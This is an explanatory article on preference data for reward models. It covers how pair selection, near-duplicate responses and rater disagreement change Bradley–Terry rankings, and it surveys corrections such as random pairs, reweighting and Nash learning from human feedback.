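Choosing clear pairs can make labels more accurate but make the dataset less representative of what people want. Label accuracy depends only on the pairs raters see, and a rule that avoids ambiguous pairs also avoids many questions people disagree on.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts with one response pair each. On 600 of them, 90% of people prefer the same response, and on the other 400, people split 55–45. If raters label everything, 76% of labels will match the majority. If they label only the 600 clear pairs, 90% will. But the developer then has no labels for the 400 prompts that divide people, and the trained model will still have to answer them.

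This loss may not matter if the 400 pairs contain equally good explanations of the same fact. It matters more if they concern religion, bluntness or how much detail to give, because the dataset then leaves out the main ways people differ.

### An example with three responses

The choice of pairs can even change which response a reward model ranks first. Imagine three responses to a prompt and a population with two groups:

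- 55% of people prefer A to B and B to C.
- 45% of people prefer B to C and C to A.

Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. If raters label all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. It predicts that only 37% of people prefer A to B, when 55% do.

This happens because each response gets a single score. Nearly half of people prefer C to A, so A can't score far above C. Everyone prefers B to C, so B has to score far above C, which pushes it above A. This effect grows as the developer collects more labels comparing B and C. The table assumes many labels, with equal numbers on A–B and A–C.

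| B–C labels for each A–B label | Predicted share preferring A to B | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | A |
| 1/8 | 50% | A and B tie |
| 1 | 37% | B |
| 10 | 21% | B |
| Number grows without limit | Approaches 10% | B |

With no B–C labels, the model gets A's comparisons right but gives B and C the same score, although everyone prefers B to C. If raters label only B–C, the data don't show how A compares with either. Training usually includes a penalty on large scores, which would leave A at zero, halfway between B and C. B would again rank first, even though nobody had compared it with A.

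Everyone agrees about B and C, so none of the B–C labels is an error. A rule that favors clear pairs would therefore improve label accuracy but worsen the model's prediction for A and B.

A developer could reasonably rank either A or B first. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but 45% of people like A least, while B is nobody's last choice. But the pair-selection rule can determine which one ranks first without the developer noticing.

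A rule that picks dissimilar pairs and a rule that picks pairs on which people agree can also favor different responses. If C is a slightly worse rewording of B, the first rule will avoid B–C and choose one of the contested pairs, while the second will choose B–C.

### Borda count

The result with equal numbers of labels follows from *Distributional Preference Learning*, in which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average share of wins against the others. In the example, A wins 55% of its comparisons on average, B wins 72.5% (the average of 45% and 100%), and C wins 22.5%.

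The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a model flexible enough to give any response any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Choosing pairs by distance or clarity violates the last assumption, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the ranking follows the Borda count over all the responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly high-income students. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it helps by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of labels will go against it.

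Better pair selection can't fully solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels on every pair. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many noisy choices from one Bradley–Terry rater would reveal how strongly that person prefers each option, but labels from a mixture of people may not.

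Borda count can also reward dishonest labeling. If the 55% who like A best falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 45% and A would come first with 55%.

Even labels on every pair may not reveal which groups exist. If half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if people are spread evenly over all six possible rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that, in general, pairwise labels can't identify the types of rater and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Asking each person to rank all three responses would tell these two populations apart.

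### Guessing the result of a contested pair

Clear pairs can be a poor basis for inferring contested preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, if we know how often people prefer each of two good responses to the same bad one, we can calculate how often they prefer one good response to the other. But *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that when the known frequencies are close to 0 or 1, small changes in them can greatly change the result.

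In one of its examples, 99% of people prefer response I to K, and 98% prefer J to K. The Bradley–Terry formula then implies that 67% prefer I to J. If the model learns 99.99% instead of 99% for the first pair, the implied share rises to 99.5%. If it learns 98.01%, the share falls to 50%. An error of about one percentage point on a clear pair can therefore make a two-to-one preference look like an even split or near unanimity.

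Sampling error alone could cause such a mistake. If 1,000 labels give 99% for I over K, and we know the 98% for J over K exactly, the 95% confidence interval for I over J runs from about 55% to 84%. Asking only 100 people to compare I and J directly would give a narrower interval, about 58% to 76%, and wouldn't depend on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

### Near-duplicate responses

The set of candidate responses also affects the ranking. If the developer in the earlier example had only A and B, A would come first. Adding C puts B first, although nobody prefers C to B. Voting theorists call B and C clones because every person ranks them next to each other, and Borda count is sensitive to clones.

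Copies of A have the opposite effect. Suppose people split evenly between A and each copy, and raters label all pairs equally often. With eight copies of A in the set, A overtakes B even though nobody's preferences have changed, because B is now compared with many more versions of the response that beats it.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) argue that adding a near-duplicate response, such as one that differs from another by a single synonym, shouldn't change a reward model much, because it provides little new information about preferences. They prove that it can change the model substantially under standard Bradley–Terry training, even when the dataset reproduces the population's preferences exactly.

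The researchers also tested this with text, using GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original dataset scored descriptions of romance highest on average, but a new model trained after the researchers added near-duplicates scored descriptions of art highest.

Their solution is to give less weight to responses that have close neighbors. Each response's weight is the share of the embedding space that is closer to it than to any other response, and each comparison's weight is proportional to the product of its two responses' weights. In a two-dimensional example, adding a near-duplicate of a response with a weight of 0.375 gives the two a combined weight of 0.42 and hardly changes the weights of the other responses. On the Paris data, this method gave about the same scores with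 and without the near-duplicates.

The Paris experiment used one prompt and simulated raters, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. The method also relies on embeddings to recognize duplicates, so it could treat the two medicine doses as near-duplicates.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that comparisons between near-duplicates provide little new signal, so avoiding them saves labels. But the duplicates remain in the candidate set. If a model writes ten versions of one answer and one version of another, a rule that picks dissimilar pairs will still compare the rare answer with some version of the common one.

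### Dissimilar responses that reveal disagreement

REAL uses dissimilar responses to find pairs on which people agree. In the study behind Community Alignment, a preference dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues argue for using them for a different purpose, to learn how and where people disagree.

The researchers first compared people's choices in the five-country survey described earlier with 21 language models' responses to the same 60 everyday prompts. They classified responses on two scales from international surveys of values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security ("survival") to one on individual autonomy ("self-expression"). People's choices varied widely on both scales, but nearly all the models' responses in English leaned toward secular and self-expression values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

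Choosing a different pair can't fix this if all the candidates express the same values. When the researchers sampled four responses independently from one model, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Sampling more responses would help, but slowly. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, a set of 16 would include at least one traditional response 48% of the time. That figure would be lower if the chance varied between prompts. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help.

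The researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar responses less likely to appear in the same set. They asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without specifying which values.

| Share of four-response sets that include | Independent sampling | Negatively correlated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A traditional response | 15% | 60% |
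| A survival response | 30% | 53% |

They then tested whether training could teach a model each set of values, using the prompts from PRISM. With independently sampled responses, fine-tuned models beat the original model about as often as expected by chance. With negatively correlated samples, they won about 70–90% of the time. Samples from one model worked much better than PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models.

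This experiment shows that the candidate responses limit what a model can learn from training. But GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method captures real people's preferences. Instructing a model to express diverse values could also exaggerate disagreement by producing responses that few users would ever see.

Community Alignment itself uses human labels, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose among three negatively correlated responses and one ordinary response from Llama. At least 10 people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. The median person made 67 comparisons, so researchers can also study one person's preferences across many prompts.

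### Why agreement rates aren't comparable

A dataset designed to reveal disagreement should have lower inter-rater agreement than one made of clear pairs, even if the raters are equally careful. Suppose the same people label two datasets that mix clear pairs, where 90% of raters prefer the same response, with close pairs, where 60% do. If the first dataset has 80% clear pairs and the second has 20%, two random raters will agree 76% of the time on the first and 58% on the second.

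Hwang and colleagues warn about this when they compare their experts' 55% agreement on research reports with rates of 68% to 84% in several similar studies. They attribute part of the difference to how they counted ties and part to the systems they compared, some of which were close in quality. Agreement among the same experts rose to 73% when the comparison included only the best and worst systems.

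Education researchers have had a similar problem with adaptive comparative judgment, in which judges compare pairs of students' work and software uses the results to pair pieces of similar quality. As with labeling close pairs, discussed in the previous section, the aim is to learn more from each judgment. Researchers then calculate reliability, the share of variation in the estimated scores that reflects real differences between students.

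Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, found in simulations that adaptive pairing could produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. If judges toss a coin for every pair, some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then pairs them with other lucky winners. An essay that keeps winning appears to have beaten strong opponents, so the model gives it a very high score. The scores can then spread out as if the essays really differed.

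In this case selection favors close pairs and inflates reliability, whereas selecting pairs with a clear preference inflates agreement. Higher reliability or agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean the judges were better.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, report that one assessment platform made its pairing less adaptive because of these concerns, and that another stopped developing an adaptive method. They think adaptive pairing is still worth using if the analysis accounts for it. They simulated assessments of 100 items, each appearing in 20 comparisons, and tested four statistical corrections, only one of which is widely used in the field. All four greatly reduced the bias in the scores when pairs were random, but only one did when pairing was adaptive, and it wasn't the widely used one. A developer who changes how pairs are chosen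 may therefore also have to change how the reward model is fitted.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Developers who filter out contested pairs treat disagreement as noise. This makes sense if raters are guessing, but it discards information if they have firm, opposing views. As described earlier, one anonymous label per person can't distinguish these cases. Saravanan and colleagues add a third case that produces the same labels, in which people have no preference and answer only because they have to.

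Each of the three cases calls for a different response. A developer could collect more labels to average out the guesses, personalize the model for the two camps, or have the model ask the user what they want.

Researchers can separate these cases by giving some raters the same pair twice and by letting raters say they have no preference. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably choose the right response only when they did both. The rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts their own earlier answer, measures lasting differences between people. If two people disagree on 48% of pairs and one person contradicts themselves on 20%, lasting differences account for 28 percentage points. Their repeat test assumes that the second answer is independent of the first, given the person's views, so raters who remember their earlier answer would make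 preferences look more stable than they are.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who warned that some raters have no preference, cite a 1964 study of political opinion in which people who answered the same questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. But in their own analysis of two datasets of human feedback, inconsistent ratings didn't cancel out as random noise would. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So a developer can't assume that unreliable labels are harmless in large numbers. But if inconsistent raters also hold different views from other people, removing them changes the population that the labels represent.

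Raters can each be consistent and still be answering different questions. One person may understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both could give the same answers every time, and their disagreement would still come from the instructions. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend fixing the question instead of personalizing the model.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement contains useful information. HH-RLHF combines labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and an ordinary reward model has no input showing which instruction a rater followed. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the combined data and tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The ordinary model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. When they instead trained a model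 to predict a range of scores for each response and used a score near the bottom of that range, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

The method works because conflicting labels produce a wide range of scores, from which the developer can see that a response is good by one standard and bad by another. If the developer had kept only pairs on which both standards agreed, the model would have had much less opportunity to learn where they conflict.

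### How can a developer correct for pair selection?

The simplest safeguard is to set aside part of the labeling budget for random pairs. If two people label each of 1,000 random pairs, the developer can estimate inter-rater agreement to within about three percentage points. Developers who do this with similar prompts and responses can compare their rates. Random pairs also make a better test set, because a reward model that does well on clear pairs may do badly on contested pairs that were left out of its training data. But random pairs can't reveal a preference for a kind of response that is missing from the candidates.

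To learn how people divide, the developer also needs several raters on contested pairs. One approach is to collect three labels per pair and add ten more whenever the three disagree. This would select 75% of evenly split pairs, along with 27% of pairs with p = 0.9. The developer should estimate p from the ten new labels only, because the first three always include a disagreement and would make a clear pair look contested.

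If the developer knows how likely each pair was to be chosen, they can correct for selection by weighting each label in inverse proportion to that probability. If B–C gets ten times as many labels as each of the other pairs, each B–C label counts one-tenth as much, which gives the same result as equal numbers of labels would. Weighting can't make up for pairs that had no chance of being chosen, so it can't correct a rule that always picks the most dissimilar pair.

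Choosing some pairs at random makes reweighting possible but inefficient. Suppose a developer has 16 responses per prompt and chooses the most dissimilar pair 80% of the time and a random pair otherwise. A label on any other pair then has to count about 480 times as much as a label on the most dissimilar one. For estimating averages over all pairs, 10,000 labels collected this way would be only about as informative as 2,000 labels on random pairs. Nearly all the useful information would come from the random choices, so the developer might as well analyze those separately.

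The developer also has to decide what the weights should represent. Giving every pair equal weight produces the Borda count, which is sensitive to near-duplicates. The weights from Procaccia and colleagues reduce that sensitivity but depend on the embedding.

Another solution is to stop giving each response a single score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people prefer the first. In the three-response example, the model can learn that 55% prefer A to B and that everyone prefers B to C, because these numbers don't have to fit on one scale. With enough data, its predictions for these pairs don't depend on how often each one appears. It must still extrapolate to pairs that nobody labeled.

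Munos and colleagues then look for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in a majority of comparisons. In the example, that means always choosing A, the response that 45% of people like least. When no single response beats all the others, their method spreads its choices over several. They describe three nearly equal groups with conflicting preferences. Optimizing a Bradley–Terry reward always produces the same response, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one it is. Their method gives each of the three responses about a third of the time, and a tiny change in group sizes changes these shares only slightly.
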